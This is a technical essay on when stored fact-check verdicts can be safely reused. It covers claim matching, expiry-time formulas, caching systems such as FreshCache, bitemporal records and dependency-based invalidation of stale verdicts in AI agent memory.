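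A score of 0.96 therefore means the system nearly always finds a relevant article. No one has shown that 96% of the verdicts would still hold for the new claims, and the share is probably far lower for claims about prices, polls or office-holders. Many of the fact-checks in these collections are about hoaxes that will always be false, so the difference hardly matters for them.

### What rewording does to matching

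Matching can also fail when the system misses a fact-check that applies. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested this by editing claims the way social media users do. They had GPT-4o write up to five versions of each claim, then discard any that the original fact-check no longer covered. The edits added capital letters, typos or negation, swapped names, rewrote the claim, or put it into one of four dialects, including Nigerian Pidgin.

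The measure, MAP@20, is close to 1 when the right fact-check is at the top of the list and 0 when it is not in the first twenty. The table shows the change in this score before any reranking, in hundredths, on tweets from the CheckThat! 2022 task.

| Edit | all-mpnet-base-v2 (small) | sentence-t5-large | NV-Embed-v2 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Many typos | −8.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
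| One negation | +0.2 | −27.2 | −0.5 |
| All names swapped | −9.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 | −3.2 | −0.9 |

The edits hardly affect the large model, which is built from a language model. Reranking the top 50 candidates helped the weaker models, but sentence-t5-large was still 18.5 points worse on negated claims than on the originals. On this set, where the stored claims are short, reranking made the strongest model worse, increasing its loss on negated claims from 0.5 points to 7.6.

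Magomere and colleagues also tried to improve the small model's matching by training it to give an edited claim the same embedding as the original, training it further on known matches, and having GPT-4o rewrite each incoming claim into a standard form. On 721 claims from a different period and platform, the best combination raised MAP@20 from 0.525 to 0.621. But rewriting can also make matching worse. When Azadi and colleagues summarised posts before the search, one model's average success@10 fell from 0.81 to 0.74, because short summaries made different claims look alike. A rewriting step that drops "in October" would likewise make claims about different dates look alike.

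The experiment's filter kept only edits that left the fact-check valid, so it removed the edits that should break a match, such as changing October to November. This is an important limit for the study of stale verdicts. One permitted edit turns "a Harvard study" into "an Oxford study", so a model that was less sensitive to names would look more robust. Training on such pairs pushes the two embeddings together. Fact-checkers want this when a rumour cites an invented study, but the same training could teach a model that it doesn't matter which pollster ran a poll. In experiments with a caching system called FreshCache, better similarity search made the reuse of stale answers more common.

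Finding the right fact-check is not always enough to judge a new claim, as negation shows. One of the original claims is that Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu, and the edited version says it is "not as deadly". The same fact-check covers both claims, and both are false because Covid-19 was deadlier than flu. A program that flipped the label for a negated claim would wrongly change "refuted" to "supported". Another version uses two negations to deny that Covid-19 is less deadly than flu, and that one is true.

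### What reuse adds to a working fact-checker

Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, measured whether matching makes verdicts more accurate. Their system searches Google for the claim and keeps only articles from 17 fact-checking sites and news agencies. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads each article and decides whether it gives a complete fact-check of the claim, with a clear verdict. If one does, the model summarises its evidence, and a version of the model trained further for this purpose gives the verdict. If none does, the system writes its own questions and searches the web for answers.

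They tested it on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Some of the collection's labels are now out of date. The system got 62.6% of the verdicts right with matching and 59.8% without it, a gain of 2.8 points, or 14 claims. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.1 points, which doesn't agree with its results table or abstract.

Matching found a usable article for 79 of the claims (15.8%), and the system judged about 60 of those (75.9%) correctly. If matching changed nothing for the other claims, a fresh search would have got about 46 of the 79 right. This is decent evidence that a professional's fact-check beats a small model's own search. But the system still got 19 claims wrong when it had an article it treated as a complete fact-check. Putta and colleagues looked at 30 errors from the whole run and found several causes. Sometimes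 the model understood the evidence but gave the wrong label, and sometimes an article covered several claims and the model used the wrong claim.

Putta and colleagues also discarded every fact-check published after the claim. The experiment needed this filter because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, and the search would otherwise return the answer. But the filter doesn't address staleness, because it accepts articles from three years before the claim as well as those from the day before. The instructions tell the model to take the claim's date into account, but Putta and colleagues did not test whether the older verdicts still held on that date, and they don't report accuracy by the age of the article. It is therefore unclear whether any of the 19 errors were stale verdicts.

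### Keeping the verdict, the article or the evidence

A system can store only the verdict, the full fact-check, or only the evidence. The November 10 unemployment check correctly refuted the 4.0% claim. The table shows how useful each kind of record from that check is on December 5.

| What the system kept | "US unemployment is 4.0%" | "US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026" |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict "refuted" | Wrong answer | No help |
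| The whole article | The judge can see that the figure is October's and look for a newer one | Supported |
| The evidence: "4.1%, October 2026, released November 6" | Does not cover November, so the judge searches | Supported |

Reusing a bare verdict takes the least work, but it gives a judge no way to notice that the verdict is out of date. Reusing a fact-checking article requires reading a few thousand words each time, but the article includes the dates and the reasoning. Evidence can settle claims that nobody has checked before, as long as its date stays attached.

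*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reuses evidence but not old verdicts. One language model breaks a claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any further attributes. A second model searches and reasons in up to five rounds. The system saves useful passages in a memory under the names of the subject and object, and consults that memory before it starts on the next claim. With GPT-5-mini on five sets of claims, the memory cut searches and other tool calls from 1,840 to 948. Macro-F1 rose on every set, by 0.02 to 0.06.

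The memory also helped weaker models. LLaMA-3.1-8B, without search, went from 0.54 to 0.65 when it could use passages that GPT-5-mini had gathered for the same benchmark. The smaller model was therefore getting evidence on the same claims it had to judge. A model without search also can't find out that a passage is old.

MERMAID saves a timestamp with each passage, but its recall step ranks passages by name, shared words and similarity in meaning, and doesn't use the timestamp to prefer newer ones. The benchmark's labels are fixed too, so this experiment could measure how much reuse saves but not how many errors old evidence causes. Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, and they list missing dates as one of four recurring causes. Their example is the claim that Canadians work an average of 1,702 hours per year, which doesn't specify a year even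 though the average changes annually.

### A slot-by-slot test

Similarity can find earlier claims that might match a new one, but a separate test has to determine whether a verdict transfers. One workable design breaks both claims into slots: the place, the thing measured or done, the value, the period, and the source or authority, such as a pollster or a court. The stored verdict also needs a validity interval, the stretch of time for which it holds. The verdict transfers only if the new claim's period falls inside that interval and all the other slots agree.

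The two claims in each of the five pairs below differ by a word or a date, and an embedding model would probably rate most pairs as very similar. The polling firms are invented.

| What differs | Stored claim, all "supported" | New claim | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | "US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026" | "US unemployment was 4.1% in November 2026" | No. November's rate was 4.0%, so the new claim is false |
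| Country | "US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026" | "Canadian unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026" | No. This needs Canada's own figures |
| Pollster | "54% backed the bill in Firm A's poll of November 3 to 6" | "54% backed the bill in Firm B's poll of November 3 to 6" | No. Firm B asked other people and may have found something else |
| Court | "A federal appeals court has ruled the Affordable Care Act's insurance mandate unconstitutional" | "The Supreme Court has ruled the Affordable Care Act's insurance mandate unconstitutional" | No. The appeals court did so in 2019, but the Supreme Court never has |
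| Day of the question | "US unemployment is 4.0%", asked on December 5, 2026 | "US unemployment is 4.0%", asked on December 20, 2026 | Yes. Both mean the latest official rate, which will still be November's |

Only the last verdict can be reused. The wording of that pair doesn't show why, so the system has to work out the period first.

If a new claim differs from an earlier one only in its value, a system can reuse the earlier evidence but not the verdict. For example, if a store holds "US unemployment was 4.1% in November 2026: refuted" along with the official figure of 4.0%, that figure supports a new claim that the rate was 4.0%.

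Many claims leave slots empty. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example of a post, translated from Bengali, saying that educational institutions are reopening from January 18. The text names no country, and they suggest guessing Bangladesh from the language. That is a sensible way to rank candidates but a weak basis for a verdict, because people in the Indian state of West Bengal also write in Bengali. The post also gives no year, so the system would have to take it from the posting date. If the system can't fill a slot that affects the answer, it should run a new check.

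The test is too strict for some invented stories. The two Mumbai messages give different lengths and cities for the lockdown, but a fact-check that found no order for any lockdown would refute both. A designer can store what the evidence ruled out, in this case "no military lockdown ordered in Mumbai or Pune as of this date", and compare new claims with that broader statement. The statement still needs its date, since a government could order a lockdown the following week.

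Language models can fill in the slots, with some errors. Cao and colleagues checked 200 of their system's breakdowns and found mistakes in 1.5% of subjects, 4% of relations and 7.3% of objects. They give no error rate for attributes, which would usually hold a month or a pollster's name. Most errors of this kind cause a mismatch and lead only to an unnecessary check. Dropping the month from both claims is harmful, because the two empty slots appear to match. For anything that changes over time, the system should treat a missing period as a mismatch.

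## Setting an expiry time for a stored verdict

Even a saved verdict that matches the claim exactly may have gone stale. The simplest protection is an expiry time, the age after which the system must recheck the claim before reusing its verdict. Engineers call this time to live (TTL).

Many caches apply one expiry time to everything. Regmi and Pun (2024), in *GPT Semantic Cache*, describe a cache that deletes entries once they reach a set age. They suggest that a bank's chatbot could use it to answer both "How do I reset my online banking password?" and "What are the interest rates for savings accounts?" A bank may change its rates many times before it changes its password page, so no single expiry time suits both questions. In their experiments, 92.5% to 97.3% of the reused answers fitted the new question, but they did not test whether any answer had gone out of date.

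### Claims that change on a calendar

The truth of some claims changes only on dates known in advance. A verdict on "US unemployment is 4.0%" from November 10 should expire at 8:30 a.m. on December 4, when the next figure comes out. A verdict from the afternoon of December 3 should expire at the same time, although it is less than a day old. A one-day expiry time would cause needless rechecks throughout November, and the system could still reuse the December 3 verdict for hours after it went stale.

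A recheck at 8:31 may run before the search engine has found the new release, in which case the judge reads October's figure and returns "refuted" again. If the system then sets the next expiry for January, the stale verdict stays in use for another month. The system should set the January expiry only when the evidence includes November's figure, and otherwise recheck within the hour. The same rule covers a late release, since the old figure is still the latest until the new one appears.

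A term of office has a scheduled end, but the holder can resign or die before it. A verdict about who holds the office should therefore expire on the last day of the term or when the chance of an early departure passes some limit, whichever comes first. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The system should check the verdict again on that date, though the legislature may well have renewed the law. The legislature can also repeal the law early, so this verdict also needs a limit on the chance of early repeal.

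Often there is no fixed date on which a claim will stop being true. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) collects questions whose official answers in well-known test sets had gone out of date, and groups them by how predictable the change was. The host city of the next Winter Olympics changes on schedule, the Attorney General for England and Wales changes now and then, and the largest economy in Africa changes with little warning.

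Publishers sometimes know best when their own work will go out of date. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labels that publishers embed in web pages, has a property called *expires* that a fact-checker can use to give the date after which a fact-check may no longer be relevant. Schema.org's usage count for *expires* in July 2026 was between 1,000 and 10,000 domains across all types of content, including videos and news articles. A judge should respect such a date when it finds one, but a missing date doesn't mean that a fact-check is permanent.

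### Claims that need no expiry time

Before estimating how fast a claim changes, a system can set aside the claims that never change. Pletenev and colleagues call a question evergreen if its answer stays the same over time and mutable if it doesn't. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most came from real users of an AI chat assistant, and trained linguists labelled them. Because most of the users' questions were mutable, the researchers added 1,449 synthetic evergreen ones. They used 3,487 questions for training and 1,270 for testing.

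They then trained a small classifier, EG-E5, and compared it with 12 general language models given ten worked examples in their instructions. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each label is and averaged over the seven languages.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

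The classifier is small enough to run on every claim, and it beat much larger general models, though those models all have successors that may do better.

EG-E5's mistakes matter more than its average score. It wrongly classified evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. Treating the area of Liechtenstein as changeable leads to a few needless checks, but the opposite mistake permanently stores a verdict that should expire. EG-E5 made that mistake on questions such as "What is the most popular social network in the world?" and "How many works has Stephen King written?" Claims that involve superlatives or facts about living people should have an expiry time whatever the classifier returns.

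A model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for such a classifier, since a model can be confident in an outdated answer. On 400 of the questions, two standard measures of uncertainty correlated only weakly with the mutable label, at 0.17 to 0.35 across 11 models. Pletenev and colleagues also recorded when GPT-4o searched the web for these questions, and the evergreen label predicted those searches better than any uncertainty measure did.

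The label "mutable" is not enough to set an expiry time, though. It covers both a live football score and the name of a king, and a verdict on the score needs an expiry time thousands of times shorter than a verdict on the king's name.

### From a change rate to a chance of being stale

For claims that change without notice, the usual tool is a change rate, written λ: how often, on average, the truth of this kind of claim changes. If changes come at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate, they form what statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of at least one change within time *t* is then

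1 − e^(−λ*t*).

A claim that changes once a year on average has λ = 1/365 per day. The chance that its verdict has changed is 7.9% after 30 days and 63% after a year. The half-life, the age at which this chance reaches 50%, is ln 2/λ, or 253 days here.

Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out this formula for copies of web pages, assuming that pages change according to a Poisson process. To test the assumption, they downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched those expected from a Poisson process. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still calls this the most standard assumption for web pages. It is less clear whether it holds for verdicts, because court rulings and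 resignations come in bursts. Claims such as "unemployment is 4.1%" can also become true again after becoming false, so the formula overstates the risk that old verdicts on them are wrong.

The chance at the moment of expiry is the worst case, because readers who ask earlier face a smaller risk. If questions arrive evenly, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula gives the average share of answers that are still fresh as

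(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*),

where *T* is the expiry time. Checking a page exactly as often as it changes keeps the copy fresh only 63% of the time. To reach 80%, the checks have to come about twice as often as the changes. For short expiry times the average share of stale answers is roughly half the risk at expiry, so a designer who promises "at most 10% stale" should state which figure that means.

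Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, give each category of question its own expiry time, for example seven days for programming questions and five minutes for financial data. This is much better than using the same expiry time for every category. But they overstate the risk of staleness by multiplying the chance of change per period by the number of periods. In their example, a stock price has a 20% chance of changing in 5 minutes, and they conclude that an expiry time of 15 minutes raises staleness to 60%. If the chance of change is the same in each period, the chance that the price has not changed after three periods is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance that it has changed is about 49%.

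| Expiry time | Multiplying | Risk at expiry, constant rate | Average over all reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 49% | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 120% | 74% | 45% |

Multiplying the daily chance of change by the number of days works well when the risk is small, but it can give impossible results, such as a 120% chance. For programming questions, with a 0.01% chance of change per day, it gives 0.03% after three days and 0.09% after nine. The paper reports 0.3% and 0.9%, which are ten times too high.

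Wang and colleagues also propose longer expiry times when the servers are busy, arguing that a possibly stale stock price is better than a two-second wait. They project that relaxing the cache's settings would cut traffic to overloaded models by 9% to 17%, but note that these figures are theoretical. Extending expiry times this way is a bad idea for a fact-checker, because traffic tends to peak during big news events, when verdicts go stale fastest.

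### Estimating the rate

A system can estimate a claim's change rate from its own rechecks, but each recheck shows only whether the verdict has changed since the last one, not how many times. *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates* (Grimes and Ford, 2008) gives the example of a web page that changes seven times over eight periods. A program that visits every period detects six changes, and one that visits every second period detects four. Dividing the changes detected by the time elapsed therefore underestimates the rate, and the error grows as checks become less frequent.

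They cite a correction by Cho and Garcia-Molina for regular checks. If *n* checks at equal intervals found the item unchanged *u* times, the estimated number of changes per interval is

−ln((*u* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

Suppose a system rechecked a verdict weekly for ten weeks and found that it had changed four times. Simple division gives 0.40 changes a week, while the corrected estimate is 0.48.

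If the verdict never changed, the formula gives a change rate of zero, and the system would keep the verdict forever after only ten weeks without a change. A new claim has no history to estimate from. Grimes and Ford solve both problems by adding two invented observations to every page's record, one "changed" and one "unchanged". They choose the interval length for each so that the two observations alone reproduce the spread of change rates across pages already measured. Real observations then gradually outweigh the invented ones. In a simulation with 1,000 pages, this reduced the median error of the first estimate by about 100 hours compared with starting from a random interval.

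They also suggest a separate starting point for each type of page or topic, which would suit a store of verdicts. The expiry time for a new claim about a football manager should start from the record of other claims about football managers, who lose their jobs far more often than judges do.

### FreshCache and its 10% limit

FreshCache, the caching system by Mansoor and colleagues, turns change rates into a rule for reuse. It sorts questions into five classes, following those of FreshQA, an earlier question set grouped by how fast the answers change. Each class has a half-life *h*. The chance that a page behind a stored answer has changed after time *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). For the answer itself, the researchers assume a faster decay and estimate the risk as

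1 − 2^(−1.5·*t*/*h*).

They chose 1.5 by judgement, and varying it from 1 to 2 barely changed their results. FreshCache may reuse a stored answer while this risk is at most 10%. Solving for *t* gives *t* ≤ 0.101·*h*, so an answer expires after about a tenth of its half-life.

| Class | Typical content | Half-life | Answer expires after | Page changes that affected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
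| Timeless | Historical facts, definitions | 22 days | 53 hours | 4.5% |
| Slow | Company and policy facts | 16 days | 39 hours | 20.8% |
| Medium | Finance and news | 15 hours | 91 minutes | 20.2% |
| Fast | Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 33.3% |
| Real time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds | Never reused | 67.0% |

Once an answer expires, FreshCache can still reuse the list of web addresses from the old search if the risk is at most 20%, and download those pages again to write a new answer. It can also reuse saved page text if the risk is at most 35%. Above that limit, it can ask a server to send the page only if it has changed. This helped little, since only 6 of the 53 servers tested responded properly and the rest sent the full page regardless.

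To fit the half-lives, Mansoor and colleagues searched the web for 8,072 questions and downloaded the results, then returned after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days to see which pages had changed. With rewordings, the test had 31,201 questions. They count a reused entry as stale if any page behind it has changed. These are the results at 24 hours:

| Method | Stale | Searches avoided |
|---|---|---|
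| Stored answers with a fixed expiry time per class | 14.9% | 72% |
| FreshCache's three layers, each with a fixed expiry time | 23.1% | 99% |
| FreshCache with the half-life formula | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with a learned model | 0.1% | 97% |

Within a class, the half-life formula also sets a fixed expiry time, but a shorter one. FreshCache's advantage therefore comes partly from its strict limit and partly from its ability to fall back on the list of addresses. Mansoor and colleagues tested the fixed-expiry methods at eight scales, from 0.01 to 1.5 times their normal settings, and none beat FreshCache on both measures.

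The fixed-expiry method's overall stale rate of 14.9% is inconsistent with its rates by class, which are 2.6%, 9.5%, 5.9% and 0.0%, because no average of those can reach 14.9%. A likely explanation is in the caption of the table that counts reuses. In that table, the class figures come from separate runs that each began with an empty cache, while the total comes from one run in which a question could reuse an answer stored for another class. If the stale rates were produced the same way, much of the 14.9% comes from questions that matched answers stored for another class, and the 11.6-point gap isn't due to better expiry times alone.

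When the researchers replaced a small embedding model with a stronger one, the fixed-expiry method's stale rate rose from 10.4% to 14.9%, because the stronger model found more old answers to reuse. FreshCache's rate fell slightly, from 3.8% to 3.3%. A team that upgrades its embedding model should therefore review its expiry times in the same week.

The number of searches avoided also overstates how often FreshCache reused a verdict. With the half-life formula, it reused a stored answer for 10,182 of the 31,201 questions, about a third. For most of the others, it reused the list of addresses and wrote a new answer.

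Pages often change without changing the answer. A page about the French Revolution may get a new banner every few weeks, but the date of the revolution stays the same. This is why even "timeless" answers expire after 53 hours. A small language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 page changes would make the stored answer wrong. Excluding the 91 real-time cases, which FreshCache never stores, the share is 24.6%.

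Mansoor and colleagues conclude that their stale rates are upper bounds, but this is wrong for many fact-checks. A verdict based on the November 6 jobs release would count as fresh on December 5, because the text of that release hasn't changed and the new figure is on a different page. Any measure that checks only the old evidence will miss this kind of staleness, which is probably the most common kind for claims about statistics.

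The learned model uses 25 features of the question, the cached entry and the websites, and can distinguish stable questions from unstable ones within a class. It looks nearly perfect on the researchers' own data, but it failed on other data. EvolvingQA has 43,453 question-answer pairs, of which 10,000 had changed. The learned model reused 15.6% of the stored answers, and 29.2% of those were wrong. Reusing answers at random would have produced errors 23% of the time. On DailyQA, which tracks answers from one day to the next, the learned model reused almost no answers. The half-life formula reused 25.1% of the DailyQA answers and got 16.3% of those wrong, well above its 10% limit.

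Those two tests measured changed answers rather than changed pages, so they are more relevant to stored verdicts than the headline figures are. The rule also did worse when tested outside the period it was fitted to. Its stale rate was 1.4% when the half-lives were fitted and tested on the same data, but 3.3% a day later when they were fitted to the first hour alone, because a single rate can't describe both quick edits and slow drift. A designer who borrows FreshCache should keep the formula and refit the half-lives on verdicts that changed.

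### The cheapest expiry time

A 10% limit applies equally to a claim that one person asks about and a claim that ten thousand ask about. A designer can instead weigh the cost of a check against the loss from stale answers. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *q* the number of questions per day, *L* the loss from one stale answer, λ the number of changes per day and *T* the expiry time in days.

Checks cost *c*/*T* per day. The average share of stale answers is 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), which is close to λ*T*/2 when λ*T* is small. Stale answers then cost about *qL*λ*T*/2 per day, and the total is

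cost per day ≈ *c*/*T* + *qL*λ*T*/2.

A longer expiry time lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *qL*λ/2, equals zero:

*T* ≈ √(2*c* / (*qL*λ)).

Ling and Mi (2004) proved the same formula for web caches in *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, with a single constant in place of *qL*. Their model adds a separate loss for every update the cache has missed. A wrong verdict doesn't become more wrong when the facts change again, so their formula fits verdicts only when a second change before expiry is unlikely.

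Suppose a check costs $0.05, 100 people a day ask about the claim, each stale answer costs $0.10, and the truth changes once a year. The expiry time that minimizes total cost is √(2 × 0.05 / (100 × 0.10 / 365)), or about 1.9 days.

| Expiry time | Checks, per day | Stale answers, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $0.100 | $0.007 | $0.107 |
| 1.9 days | $0.026 | $0.026 | $0.052 |
| 7 days | $0.007 | $0.095 | $0.102 |
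| 30 days | $0.002 | $0.400 | $0.402 |

A fresh check for every question would cost $5.00 a day. Rechecking a claim that changes about once a year every two days is worthwhile because each check serves about 190 readers. Nobody knows *L* precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in estimating it. If the true loss is four times the estimate, the best expiry time is half as long, and using the original expiry time costs only 25% more than necessary. *L* can be far above ten cents. At $10 per stale answer, perhaps for a claim about a drug dose, the best expiry time is under five hours.

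The approximation fails for claims that change on a schedule, because their rate of change isn't constant. The risk is practically zero until the release and jumps at 8:30 that morning. The approximation also fails when λ*T* isn't small. If the claim changes every three days and one person a day asks about it, with the same costs as before, the formula gives 1.7 days, while the exact optimum is 2.2. If *c*λ is greater than *qL*, rechecking on any schedule is worse than never rechecking.

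Rarely asked claims need a different rule, because the result of a scheduled check may expire before anyone uses it. *SwiftCache* (2024), a study of caches that serve web content, proves for its cost model that the cheapest policy renews an item only when a request arrives after the item has passed a threshold age. If a fresh verdict will probably serve only one reader, the system should reuse the old one only while the expected loss from a stale verdict, *L*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)), is less than the cost of a new check, *c*. With the ten-cent loss and a claim that changes once a year on average, that allows reuse for 253 days, when the verdict has an even chance of being stale. Most people would find this unacceptable in a fact-checker, which suggests that ten cents underestimates the loss from a false verdict. With a $10 loss, the limit is 1.8 days.

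A system may be limited by a fixed number of checks per day rather than by money. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five checks a day to divide among them. They found that the most copies stay fresh when the pages get 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 checks respectively. The fastest-changing page gets none because a copy of it would be out of date again almost at once. Checking each page in proportion to how often it changes is worse than checking them all equally. For 100 million pages with an average of one check each per month, they predicted that proportional checking would keep 12% of the copies fresh, against 57% for equal checking and 62% for the best mix. In their model, a copy that is never checked stays in use, but a store of verdicts should delete such a verdict and check the claim when someone asks.

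None of these formulas includes the chance that the recheck is wrong. If a weak AI judge does the rechecks, a professional fact-checker's verdict should therefore have a longer expiry time than the formulas give.

### Claims about AI systems

Claims about what AI can do go out of date quickly and without notice, but nobody has measured how quickly. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study came out. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 35 of the studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the models tested. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the studies by hand,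 so the figures don't describe the whole field, and the "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor.

The audit does show that a judge should count a verdict's age from the date of the test, as with a poll. Three of the preprints appeared on July 15, 2026, but the newest models they tested were already between 455 and 722 days old. A judge that counted from the publication date would treat their findings as new.

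A claim's wording matters as much as its age when setting an expiry time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the test set-ups differed. The claim "GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified" needs no expiry time, but "Language models can fix about a third of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified" was out of date as soon as a better model came out. Iacono expects rankings and claims about what AI can't do to go out of date this way, and findings about how students or hospitals use AI to last longer. The audit proposes reviewing the sensitive claims after a major new release or a change in the tested product, with a fixed review date as an alternative. A store of verdicts can do both by giving "AI can't do this" an expiry time of a few weeks and withdrawing the verdict sooner if a new model arrives.

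## Withdrawing a stored verdict when its evidence changes

An expiry time only estimates how long a verdict will hold. If a system also records the evidence for each verdict, it can withdraw the verdict when that evidence changes, which engineers call invalidation. Invalidation responds to events whose timing can't be predicted, such as a court ruling or a corrected data series, and leaves alone verdicts whose evidence has not changed.

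### What the record needs

On November 10, 2026, the judge in the running example refuted "US unemployment is 4.0%". A usable record of that verdict looks something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and period | "US unemployment is 4.0%", meaning the latest official rate |
| Verdict | Refuted |
| Validity interval | From November 6, 2026, 8:30 a.m.; end not yet known |
| Date of check | November 10, 2026 |
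| Source and version | Unemployment rate for October, 4.1%, as released on November 6 |
| Other verdicts it rests on | None |

The validity interval starts before the check because the evidence came out on November 6. The verdict therefore also applies to the claim if it was made on November 8.

The last field is for claims that combine other claims. "US unemployment fell in October 2026" depends on the verdicts that September's rate was 4.2% and that October's was 4.1%. If the annual revision in January raises October's rate to 4.2%, the combined claim becomes false, and probably no news story will report that. The system can find the change only through this field.

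*TOKI* (2026) describes a similar record for the memory of AI agents. Each record stores a fact's subject, relation and object, the period when the fact was true, the period when the database treated it as current, its origin, and a confidence score. A fact-checker could use the score to rank a professional's verdict above a small model's.

### When a fact held and when the system recorded it

In databases, valid time is the period when a fact is true in the world. Transaction time, or recorded time, is the period when the database holds the fact as its current entry. A database that keeps both is bitemporal.

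In an invented example, a state law banning electric scooters from pavements takes effect on January 1, 2025. A court strikes it down on June 10, and an appeals court restores it on March 3, 2026. A fact-checking system records each event two days late.

| Is the ban in force? | Valid time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | From January 1, 2025 | January 3 to June 12, 2025 |
| Yes | January 1 to June 10, 2025 | From June 12, 2025 |
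| No | From June 10, 2025 | June 12, 2025 to March 5, 2026 |
| No | June 10, 2025 to March 3, 2026 | From March 5, 2026 |
| Yes | From March 3, 2026 | From March 5, 2026 |

A reader who asks today whether the ban was in force on June 11, 2025 should get "no", from the fourth row. But the system answered "yes" on June 11, because nobody had entered the ruling yet. An editor who wants to know why has to look up the rows that were current that day, which returns the first row. *post-graph-rag* (2026) argues that an organisation needs this second kind of lookup to explain a decision it made on the evidence it had. The lookup also has to hide anything entered later, as *TGMS* (2026) specifies, or the editor would see an end date that wasn't in the system on June 11.

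*TGMS* also has separate operations for changes in the world and errors in the record. If the world changed, the system closes the entry's valid time, and the entry stays correct for its own period. If the entry was wrong, say because a clerk typed June 1 instead of June 10, the system closes its recorded time and enters a replacement. A stale verdict needs the first operation. The second is for a verdict that was wrong from the start or that rests on a figure the publisher later revised.

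A later court ruling can change the verdict on a claim about the past. If the appeals court holds that the scooter ban was valid all along, "the ban was valid law in September 2025" becomes true in hindsight, but "police could enforce the ban in September 2025" stays false, so the two claims need separate rows.

The recorded valid time can be wrong. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), it typically comes from the date of the conversation in which the fact came up. If a user first mentioned the June ruling in August, the system would date the end of the ban to August.

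### Recording reasons, from 1979 to AI agents

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stored each belief with a justification, a list of the other beliefs that had led to it. When a belief lost its support, the program followed the justifications forward and withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, except those with another valid justification. In a later summary, Doyle noted that the same method works for any stored result, as long as the program records what each result was computed from.

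Doyle's program had a justification for every belief because explicit rules produced each one. But an AI agent reads prose and usually saves only its conclusion. In experiments reported in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting a source fact but leaving the old conclusion in memory lowered the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%, because the agent kept retrieving the old conclusion.

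A conclusion can still be true after its evidence changes. "US unemployment is below 5%" is still true after the rate moves from 4.1% to 4.0%. Withdrawing a verdict should therefore mean only that the system must check it again, not that the opposite is true. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds a sensible precaution, a list of checks that failed or never finished. The next round then covers everything that depends on the newly changed sources or on the listed checks.

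### Tether: links written early and used late

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that may publish only software packages that pass verification. In one simulated history, an agent verifies a library called grouse, a component that grouse uses, and the key that signs the component. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The note "grouse passed verification" was true when the agent wrote it, but it doesn't mention the key.

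A fact-checker faces the same problem when a journal retracts a dataset, because the retraction notice names the dataset but the stored verdict is about a claim from a study that used it.

Their method, Tether, works in four steps:

1. After each conversation, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related notes, and writes new notes.
2. When it notes a verdict, it also lists the exact versions of the things the verdict rests on. This is the easiest time to do so, since the relation is usually in the conversation it has just read.
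3. At each later request, an ordinary program goes through the whole store, finds everything marked as failed or superseded by a newer version, and follows the links forward through any number of steps.
4. The program presents each affected verdict as unsettled. The agent never sees the links. It only sees that it has no valid verdict, so it runs a check.

To test this, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, which generates simulated histories. The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 720 requests to publish, covering 2,903 items. The table shows how often the agent published a failing item when the fault lay one or more steps upstream, and how many checks it ran per item.

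| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None; check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain notes | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0, a published memory system | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, another | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, another | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain notes, withdrawing every verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
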